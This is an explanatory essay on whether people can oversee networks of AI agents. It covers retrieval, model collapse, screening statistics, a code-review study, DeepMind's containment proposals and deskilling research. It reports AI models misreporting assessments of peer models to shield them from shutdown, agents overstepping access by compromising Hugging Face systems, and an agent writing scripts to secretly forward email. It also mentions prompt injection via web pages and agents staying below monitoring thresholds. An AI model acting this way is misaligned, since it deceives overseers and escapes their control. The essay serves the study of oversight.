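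The inference from one model to a network is weaker still. All the voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning come from the same training, so if the model learned a false claim about the kidney drug, the sceptical voice is affected too. The voices also share one text, whereas separate agents have to summarise their work for each other and can lose information that way. If anything, a model that can already debate within its own reasoning has less need of a second copy. Kim, Lai and colleagues suggest giving groups of agents diverse perspectives and expertise, which is a reasonable idea to test, but every experiment they ran took place inside a single model.

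### What retrieval adds

Models that share a false belief can still correct it if they look the matter up. A retrieval system may store documents as embeddings, convert the user's question into an embedding too, and select the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Or the model may write search terms, as the researcher's model does. Either way, software adds the text it finds to the model's input.

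Let *r* be the chance that the search finds a passage with the right answer, *u* the chance that the model then uses it correctly, and *m* the chance that the model is right when the search fails. Its accuracy is

*ru* + (1 − *r*)*m*

If *r* is 0.9, *u* is 0.95 and *m* is 0.4, the model is right 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent from memory alone. For an obscure question, *r* might fall to 0.5. If the search also returned misleading pages that reduced *m* to 0.2, accuracy would drop to 57.5 per cent.

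Web search can make a model much more accurate on simple facts. *New tools for building agents* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that GPT-4o correctly answered 90 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with web search and 38 per cent without it. Harder questions need more than access to a search engine. *BrowseComp* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions whose answers are easy to check but take many searches to find. GPT-4o correctly answered 0.6 per cent of them without browsing and 1.9 per cent with it, while OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained to keep searching and revise its approach, answered about half. Newer models do much better on both kinds of question, but the comparison still shows the difference between having access to information and knowing how to look for it.

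### News and unreliable sources

News is a hard test of retrieval because the facts change after training ends and many people publish false ones. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect references in 31 per cent of answers. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information, appeared in 20 per cent.

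The broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their reporting, and a missing reference does less harm than a false statement. But a bad reference defeats one of the main purposes of retrieval, which is to let readers check the answer. The medical researcher can open any of the sixty papers behind her summary, but that doesn't help her much if the summary cites the wrong paper for the claim she is checking.

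NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data about false claims, tests whether chatbots repeat claims it has already identified as false. In its August 2025 audit, ten leading chatbots did so in 35 per cent of their replies, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Correct replies also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent. Over the same year, the chatbots went from declining 31 per cent of questions to declining none, which NewsGuard connected with the spread of web search. Among the questions they did answer, the share of false replies grew from about 26 to 35 per cent, which is a smaller increase than the one across all questions but still worrying.

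These rates don't describe ordinary use. NewsGuard tests models on false claims circulating online, and some of its prompts imitate a person trying to produce propaganda. Neither audit compared the same model with and without retrieval, so they show that models with retrieval still make serious errors, but not how many of those errors retrieval causes.

People can also flood the web with false pages, hoping that models will find them. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in about a third of its tests. But in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They argue that false pages do the most damage where there is little reliable coverage.

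Retrieved text can contain hostile instructions as well as false facts. A web page might include an instruction for any AI that reads it to ignore its user and recommend a certain product, and a model may follow it because the page and the user's request both reach the model as text.

Retrieval can also bring back correlated errors. Three models whose training led them to make different mistakes can all repeat the same false claim if their searches return the same article. More documents don't help if they repeat one another, just as the two trials in the researcher's review that counted the same patients provided less evidence than two separate trials would have. A network needs a way to count the independent observations behind its documents, because a search engine does not do this.

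### The supply of human writing

A network that reads the web also changes what people publish there. As models write more of the web, new models learn partly from the output of old ones. Over many generations, this can cause a loss of quality and variety called model collapse.

Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare side effect. A model learns this frequency exactly and generates 1,000 texts, which become the whole training set for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, no later model can recover it, because each is trained only on the previous model's texts. Common facts survive this process much longer than rare ones.

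In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small language model. They trained each generation on text generated by the previous one, and by the ninth, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in the training data at every stage.

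Developers do not normally throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new data to the old. In a simple statistical model, replacing it makes the error after *n* generations *n* times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*n* of the total, and its contribution to the error shrinks with the square of that share. The total then stays below

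1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its first value, however many generations follow. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when data accumulated. Developers can add a further safeguard by checking generated text before they train on it, which is fairly easy for mathematics and computer code and much harder for history or medicine.

So model collapse is a real danger under conditions that developers can avoid. But the human text they have kept includes nothing written after they collected it, such as reports of a side effect that doctors first noticed last month. A model can learn about that side effect only if somebody observes it and writes it down where the model can find it, and AI answers may reduce the reward for doing so.

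The Pew Research Center (2025) studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits where one appeared. Google may show summaries for questions that need fewer clicks anyway, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference. Sites that depend on advertising, subscriptions or volunteers still lose if fewer readers visit.

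Contributions to a website can fall as well as visits. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, with activity on Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the others. Some of the lost posts would have repeated old questions. If the lost posts had been mainly poor ones, however, users' ratings of the remaining posts should have risen, but they did not noticeably improve.

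AI companies can pay for some of what they use. Several have signed licences with news publishers, and they also hire specialists to write training material. These payments favour large publishers and subjects that the companies already know they need. They do less for a volunteer who describes an unusual software fault on a public forum after spending a day solving it.

If she solves the fault with a chatbot, her knowledge may not disappear, because the conversation records what went wrong and what fixed it, and the company may be able to train its next model on it. But only the company has access to that record, whereas any programmer could have read her solution on the forum and any developer could have learned from it.

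## Can people oversee a system they are part of?

If models share many of their mistakes, people have to notice the ones that models miss. Advocates of networks think people can do this best from inside the network, because work that passes through many people and models can be corrected at many points. Agents that divide a task also have to send one another messages, which people can read, whereas much of what happens inside a single model is still hard to understand. Bratton and colleagues therefore expect people to govern the network while being part of it.

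Critics reply that the same arrangement can undermine oversight. People can read any one message between agents, but not all of them. When forty agents and three colleagues contribute to a result, no single author can explain it. And once people need AI to tell them where to look, they are relying on the system to help them judge it. How far each side is right depends on how many actions the agents take, how many people check them and how good the checks are.

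### How much one person can check

Suppose the medical researcher's hospital now runs 20 agents that book scans, order supplies, answer emails and update records. Each takes 30 consequential actions an hour, which makes 600. A person who checks one action a minute sees 60 of them, or 10 per cent. If she picks them at random and recognises 80 per cent of the errors she sees, she catches

0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

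or 8 per cent of all errors. Now suppose a screening model reads all 600 actions and sends her the 60 it rates most suspicious. If those 60 contain 90 per cent of the errors, she catches 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. The table assumes that one action in a hundred is wrong, so that the agents make 48 errors in an eight-hour day.

| How she gets her 60 cases | Errors that reach her | Errors she recognises | Errors caught | Missed per day |
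|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% | 80% | 8% | 44 |
| Good screener | 90% | 80% | 72% | 13 |
| Mediocre screener | 50% | 80% | 40% | 29 |
| Good screener, inattentive checker | 90% | 40% | 36% | 31 |

The ninefold improvement over random choice comes entirely from the screener, so the hospital's oversight now depends on the quality of a model that somebody else has to oversee. A screener trained on much the same text as the agents may miss the errors they tend to make. The checker would find this hard to notice. If the errors she sees fall from about five an hour, the rate with a good screener, to three, the rate with a mediocre one, she may well conclude that the agents have improved.

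The hospital could hire nine more people and check everything, but that would use up much of what it saved by using agents. Or it could check only the actions that can't be undone. If those are one in 20, she would have 30 an hour to check and two minutes for each. A fixed rule can pick out many of them without a model's judgement, for example by flagging every payment and every message to someone outside the hospital.

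In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a barrier of this kind, where a person verifies an agent's code, payments or outside messages before they take effect. They doubt it would be enough, because a highly capable system might produce more requests than people could verify, or manipulate the people verifying them.

### Code review at one software company

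Software companies have already run into the problem of volume. Programmers submit each change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

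The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about nine in ten pull requests as written by AI, and the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

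These percentages don't show that the total tripled. If we take the shares and the growth from the same starting point, there were 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start.

| Pull requests | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |

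People were therefore doing more reviewing than before. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The number of changes that reached the product without any person reviewing them grew about ninefold, and the number of lines grew by more, since the median pull request went from 35 lines to 61.

The researchers read two measures as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. They caution that these measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The measures also depend on somebody noticing a fault, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code.

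The figures don't rule out the optimistic view that the company had been reviewing too much and that AI reviewers now do the routine part as well as people did. To their credit, human reviewers still scrutinised AI's work. AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to merging. The loss of oversight came mostly from the volume of changes, and from a decision late in the study to let software approve some of them automatically.

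This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. But the target counted merged changes regardless of who had read them, so the company could meet it even as human review declined. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how closely. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can be merged without human review, so that even if a third of the code still goes unread, someone has chosen which third.

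### Trusting the screener

A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it and found nothing wrong, or she may have trusted the earlier AI review. Trusting the AI review this way would be automation bias, which leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems because the machine raised no alarm. Missing a problem is probably the more dangerous mistake in a large network, since most actions raise no alarm and nobody looks at them again.

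It is easy to understand why a checker might approve agents' actions without reading them. If one action in a hundred is wrong, she will still be right 99 per cent of the time. If she instead reads randomly chosen actions at a rate of one a minute, she will find an error about every 100 minutes. Once the agents improve to one error in a thousand, she will find one about every 17 hours. Staying attentive is therefore hardest with the systems people have most reason to trust, because checking them so rarely turns up an error.

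People can also trust machines too little. The physicians in Goh's 2024 trial largely failed to use the answers of a model that was more accurate than they were. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference that tried out AI reviews of submitted papers, only 13.8 per cent of survey respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). About half thought the AI review had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

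Such surveys cannot settle whether AI has influenced people's judgment, because people may not notice the influence. A direct test would give two groups the same work with the same faults, and tell only one group that an AI system had checked the work and found no faults. The difference in how many faults the two groups miss would measure automation bias.

Peer review also offers evidence about AI screeners. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Three AI reviewers together picked out 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46 per cent of the panel's specific criticisms. AI reviewers also repeated one another more often, making the same criticism of the same passage at a rate of 20.9 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent between human reviewers.

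A hospital that replaced its human checkers with three AIs could therefore lose about half of the objections that people would have raised. But replacing one person on a panel with one AI barely reduced the variety of criticisms, and 81.8 per cent of the points that only the AI reviewers made were correct. These results favour a mixed panel whose human members read the work itself, not just the AI's comments. The percentages may not apply to the hospital, because criticising a scientific paper is far slower than checking 600 actions an hour.

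A screener may also give a false report. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven leading models by researchers at two Californian universities. The results suggest that an agent in charge of another may not assess it accurately if a poor assessment could lead people to shut it down. If so, the hospital should not tell its screener which agent took an action or what will follow from the verdict. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want to hide the details of monitoring from the agents, so that none can keep its behaviour just below the level that triggers an alarm.

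Agents working side by side are no more dependable as a check on each other. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that treated its peers' conduct as a reason to continue doing something harmful. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* reports that other agents have refused to join in. A refusal is better than nothing, but it helps a human overseer only if she learns of it. If an agent quietly drops out, she learns nothing and the others continue.

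### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include those that sort job applicants or help decide who gets a loan or a public benefit. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

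Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force that July postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even if the hospital trained its checker, warned her about automation bias and gave her a stop button, she would still see only 60 of the 600 actions. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risks and the system's degree of autonomy, so a regulator could object, but it sets no minimum for the share of errors that people must catch. It is also written for a recognisable system with a developer and a user, which makes it hard to apply to a temporary team of agents from several companies that forms for one task and then dissolves.

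### Abilities that no single agent has

A hospital could test each of its AI agents separately and thoroughly and still miss what they can do together. Tomašev and colleagues use the name patchwork AGI for general intelligence that emerges from a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Each agent passes on the parts of a task that another can do better or more cheaply. One hospital agent might read patient records, another negotiate with suppliers and a third write and run software. Together they might be able to manage a pharmacy, which none of them could do alone.

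People can be part of such a network too. Tomašev and colleagues still count it as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert jobs or physical errands. A pharmacist who confirms the label on a box for the agents takes part in the process but doesn't oversee it. A person's involvement is therefore poor evidence of human control. It matters more whether that person can see what the task is for and refuse it.

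Patchwork AGI might also arrive without anyone noticing, because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents whose connections become dense and lasting.

Groups of agents can also fail in ways that their members do not. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) summarises a 2025 taxonomy by more than forty researchers that divides these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In a hospital, two booking agents might each leave the last scanner appointment for the other to fill (miscoordination), agents for two wards might bid against each other for the same nurse (conflict), or a purchasing agent and a supplier's agent might settle on a price that suits both of them but costs the hospital more (collusion).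 In all three cases, each agent's own record could look normal. The taxonomy also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. One is selection pressure, which arises, for example, when customers keep whichever agents get results without asking how they got them.

Ruan's main complaint is that the same agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. He wants separate bodies to write the rules, do the work and settle disputes, which is a version of institutional alignment. His paper has not been peer reviewed and promotes his own foundation's blockchain platform. Still, separating duties is ordinary practice in accounting, where the clerk who approves an invoice does not also pay it.

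### Detection, containment and their limits

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence. Agents would trade services in a market connected to the open internet only through monitored gateways. Each agent would have to meet safety standards before entering. Automated systems and independent human overseers would watch the market. Law and insurance would cover the remaining risks.

Some of these measures are familiar from finance. A circuit breaker would slow or halt the agents automatically if, say, their transactions suddenly multiplied, and the market would reopen once somebody had worked out why. An agent would deposit money before taking on risky work, and would lose it if an independent judge found that it had acted maliciously or carelessly.

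A later version of the proposal groups the safeguards under detection, containment and liability, according to *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, a Russian press report of December 2026. Detection means continuously analysing who exchanges what with whom, and any sudden jumps in what the group can do. Containment means automatic stops and dividing the network into isolated segments. The DeepMind researchers concede that there is no convincing evidence of a patchwork AGI so far and that AGI may instead arrive as one model, but they want the rules in place before the abilities appear.

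Tomašev and colleagues' best argument for networks is that people can regulate exchanges between agents, which leave a visible trace, more easily than the hidden workings of a single mind. They claim only that a network "may potentially prove to be a more governable substrate", and that caution seems right. The advantage exists only if the agents stay inside the market and communicate through channels that people can inspect. But a hospital's agents are useful because they can reach suppliers, patients and other hospitals, and problems can spread out of the market through each of those connections.

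The layers, like models that vote, add much protection only if they fail for different reasons, and a single flaw, such as a forged identity, might get past all four. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones unless buyers will pay extra for a safety certificate. Whoever runs the central registry and the circuit breakers would also hold great power, and might come under the control of an interest group or a patchwork AGI itself.

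Automatic stops are necessary because people often learn of trouble late. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. At the hospital's rate, 20 agents working around the clock would take 86,400 actions in six days.

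But an automatic stop can only respond to what its designers thought to measure. A sudden burst of transactions is easy to measure, but a gradual shift in who gets the early appointments would probably not trigger a stop. The hospital would need someone to compare this month's appointments with last year's and ask why they differ.

### Who is responsible for a chain of agents

Suppose the researcher tells an agent never to send a patient's name outside the hospital. The agent passes part of the work to a second agent, which hires a third from another company, and so on through five handovers. If each handover preserves her instruction 97 per cent of the time, the instruction reaches the last agent with probability

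0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

so about one time in seven it does not. When a name then leaks, the last agent has followed every instruction it received, and somewhere earlier an agent has left one sentence out of a summary. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". Many participants contribute to a harm, and none of them seems to have done enough to answer for it.

They propose to make such chains traceable. Each agent, including any created by other agents, would have a cryptographic identifier, a code that is very hard to forge, tied to a legal owner. A record that nobody could alter would show who had passed what to whom. The hospital could then read one log instead of searching through five companies' files. The later version admits that nobody has built this on the necessary scale. People might copy or forge identifiers, and recording every exchange could cost too much.

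Even a perfect record of what happened doesn't establish who should pay. The later version lists the candidates as the developer of the model, the operator, the owner of the agent and the organisation that brought the agents together. Tomašev and colleagues take corporate law as a precedent, because a court can hold a company liable without identifying a guilty employee. The precedent is encouraging, but a company has a registered name, directors and assets, and a team of agents with six different owners has none of these unless the law requires somebody to register and insure it before it starts work. Neely's single accountable executive would help inside the hospital, but not with failures that arise between the hospital and its suppliers.

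The deposits also have to be large. Suppose an agent's owner can save $10,000 by skipping a safety check, and this brings a 1 per cent chance of $5 million in harm. The expected harm is $50,000, far more than the owner saves. But if the owner can lose only a $100,000 deposit, the owner's expected loss is $1,000, so skipping the check is profitable. To remove that incentive, the deposit would have to exceed $1 million, or the owner would have to be liable for the harm itself. If investigators traced only half of such cases to the right owner, the deposit would have to exceed $2 million. Better records therefore make liability more effective as well as fairer. A small firm might not be able to afford either deposit.

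Liability gives owners a reason to oversee their agents but not the ability to do so. The researcher might gladly pay for a system that never lost her instruction. If no supplier offers one, the hospital can respond to the threat of a lawsuit only by delegating less, which may sometimes be the right result.

### How to test whether people are in control

Hindustan Times reports that a UN scientific panel has described loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An organisation can find out whether it has lost control in this sense, but not by counting its overseers or their hours.

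The most informative test is to plant errors. The hospital's managers could slip 100 realistic mistakes into the agents' work before the screener sees it, then count how many the checker stops. If she stops 72, the true share that she would stop is probably between about 63 and 81 per cent. This tests the screener and the checker together, as they work on a normal day. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, including those that several models would all make, or the test will overstate how many errors the system catches. The agents must also be unable to tell a test from ordinary work.

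The managers should also have somebody review a random sample of the actions that the screener passed. If the reviewer checks 300 and finds no errors, she can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate among passed actions is below about 1 per cent. But the screener passes 540 actions an hour, so up to five errors an hour could still be getting through. Lowering that limit to one an hour would take about 1,500 checks with no errors found, or 25 hours of work at one check a minute. A hospital could spread that work over a few months for each version of its software, but it would have to start again whenever a supplier changed the model.

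A person overseeing an agent should see its unfinished work as well as its completed actions. In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Someone who read only the emails the agent sent would not have learned about the scripts.

The hospital's managers also need to practise stopping the agents. They could order a halt on an ordinary afternoon and time how long the last agent takes to stop. Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping one agent does not stop the work it has handed to others, so the hospital would need a list of every task its agents had delegated, including to outside companies. The drill should continue until staff have found and reversed the half-finished actions, such as an appointment that was cancelled but not yet rebooked.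 If the hospital cannot operate during the drill, nobody will dare to order a real halt.

Direction is harder to test. One way is to pick a past decision at random, such as one that left a patient waiting six weeks for a scan, and ask the staff to find out within a day which rule caused it, who approved the rule and how to change it. Another is to look at what the checker has rejected. If she has rejected nothing in a year, the agents may have done excellent work or she may have stopped reading, and the planted errors would show which.

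The people who run these tests should not earn a bonus for the network's output, and they need the authority to slow it down. Tomašev and colleagues ask for several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene. The company that He and colleagues studied could have started by keeping better records. Its data showed how many changes people had reviewed and how many comments they had written, but not how many of the code's faults they had caught.

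## What dependence on AI does to people, and whether it can be undone

Anyone who checks an AI system's work needs to know enough to recognise a mistake. If relying on the system erodes this knowledge, a hospital's oversight, for example, could work well this year and fail in five years, even if nobody changes the software.

Dependence can take three forms. The medical researcher may lose skill, and find and assess trials less well than she used to. She may still be able to assess a trial but lose independent judgement, believing whatever the model concludes. Or she may keep both but be unable in practice to stop using the AI, because her hospital has promised results faster than she can produce them without it.

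### Experienced doctors without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how the same 19 doctors performed without the software before and after its introduction. In the three months before, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

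A before-and-after comparison cannot separate a change in the doctors from other changes at the same time. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and there were no data on how long they looked. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients. That could mean the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had become less careful and the AI made up about half the loss.

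Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If the doctors did get worse, they probably had not forgotten how to do a colonoscopy, because they had 27.6 years of experience on average and three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for that long. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any extra missed growths were probably mostly less advanced.

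*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reported a more reassuring result from a single centre that had AI in half of its examination units. It compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the centre introduced AI still had a high detection rate when they worked without it, and the others showed no significant change. This study was also observational, but it lasted much longer than the Polish one. Together, the two results give hospitals good reason to measure how well their doctors perform without AI, but not to assume that the doctors are getting worse.

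### Students and programmers who are still learning

A beginner who relies on AI may never acquire the skill that an experienced doctor could lose. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly assigned the classes of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the no-AI group.

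Because the tools were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that the ordinary chatbot harmed learning. It is weaker evidence about which safeguard helped, because besides withholding answers, the tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong. The experiment also tested students who were learning the material, so it does not show that people who already know some mathematics would forget it.

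Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

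The screen recordings help explain the gap. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, so they probably learned more about how the library fails. Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How programmers used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
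| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69 per cent on the quiz, about the same as the programmers without AI. But they chose how to use the AI, and people who ask about concepts may learn more anyway. The groups are also tiny, and a quiz taken within the hour doesn't measure what people remember a month later. The assistant was a GPT-4o chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using agents, which require them to write fewer questions.

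Even a few minutes of AI help can affect how people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some people use GPT-5, and then took it away without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of those three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone. They also skipped more of them, 20 per cent compared with 11.

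That experiment exaggerated the difference, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People with AI could get the answers from it, so weak solvers were more likely to stay in that group. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, excluded people based on a test taken beforehand. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the group without AI 77 per cent, and the difference in how often the groups skipped problems could have been due to chance. The loss of accuracy therefore seems real but fairly small, and the loss of persistence is less certain. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, and people may try harder when more is at stake.

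Records from a longer period suggest that the effect differs between people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a pattern in their practice that may indicate reliance on AI. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those linked to the teams of two major international competitions. These competitions test people without AI, so they may select people who use it to practise better rather than to do their practice for them. Practice records cannot prove what caused the difference, since ambitious programmers may improve quickly whatever tools they use.

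### How errors grow between a person and an AI

People can keep a skill and still stop relying on their own judgement. A researcher may still be able to spot a badly designed trial, but stop looking for design faults once a model has rated the trial as sound. Over time her opinions may also move towards the model's answers, and she then includes those opinions in her next question.

Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how AI can amplify people's biases, using 1,401 participants across several experiments. In one experiment, participants briefly saw groups of faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered "sad" about 53 per cent of the time, although the groups were evenly balanced. An AI trained on their answers said "sad" about 65 per cent of the time, increasing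 the bias from 3 points to 15. New participants who saw the AI's answers then became more likely to say "sad". Similar exchanges between people did not amplify the bias in this way. Participants often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them.

These experiments show that AI can shift people's judgements. But judging faces at a glance is unlike reviewing a drug, because the participants had no papers to consult and little reason to defend their first impression. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI made people more accurate, so the same process can spread good judgement.

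A simple model shows what decides the direction. Suppose the researcher overestimates a drug's benefit by an amount *e*. The AI builds on what she has told it and states 1.2 times her error, and she moves 30 per cent of the way from her own view to the AI's. Her new error is

0.7*e* + 0.3 × 1.2*e* = 1.06*e*

so it grows by 6 per cent in each round. After ten rounds it is 1.06¹⁰ ≈ 1.79 times as large, an increase of 79 per cent. If she began by overestimating the benefit by 10 percentage points, she now overestimates it by almost 18, without having made a large change at any step.

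Now suppose the AI gives a quarter of its weight to sound independent evidence, such as trials she has not mentioned. It then states 0.75 × 1.2*e* = 0.9*e*, and her new error is

0.7*e* + 0.3 × 0.9*e* = 0.97*e*

which shrinks by 3 per cent a round, or by about 26 per cent in ten.

In this model, how far she moves towards the AI affects how fast her error changes, but not whether it grows or shrinks. If she moved 60 per cent of the way, the error would grow by 12 per cent a round in the first case and shrink by 6 per cent in the second. Her error shrinks as long as the AI gives more than a sixth of its weight to good evidence. She can also stop the growth herself. If she still moves 30 per cent towards the amplifying AI but gives another 10 per cent weight to a trial she has read on her own, her error becomes 0.6*e* + 0.36*e* = 0.96*e*. In real conversations an AI may also contradict its user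 or settle on a fixed answer, but a small amount of outside evidence in every round can outweigh a lot of agreement.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI to search 1.5 million real conversations with its chatbot Claude for exchanges that could lead people to believe something false about their situation, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. In some severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed others were persecuting them, or wrote whole personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

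These rates describe the potential for harm, since a transcript does not show what somebody believed or did a month later. The study covered one company's product and did not follow the same people to see whether they grew more dependent. Severe cases became more common over time, though Claude's users and what they talk about may also have changed. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so a company that trains its model to earn good ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

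### When stopping is no longer practical

People may be unable to stop using AI even if they have lost neither skill nor judgement. For an individual, the difficulty often starts with other people's expectations. If colleagues know that a researcher can deliver a review in two weeks with AI, she may struggle to justify taking six without it. Her past searches and notes may also be in a format that no other system can read.

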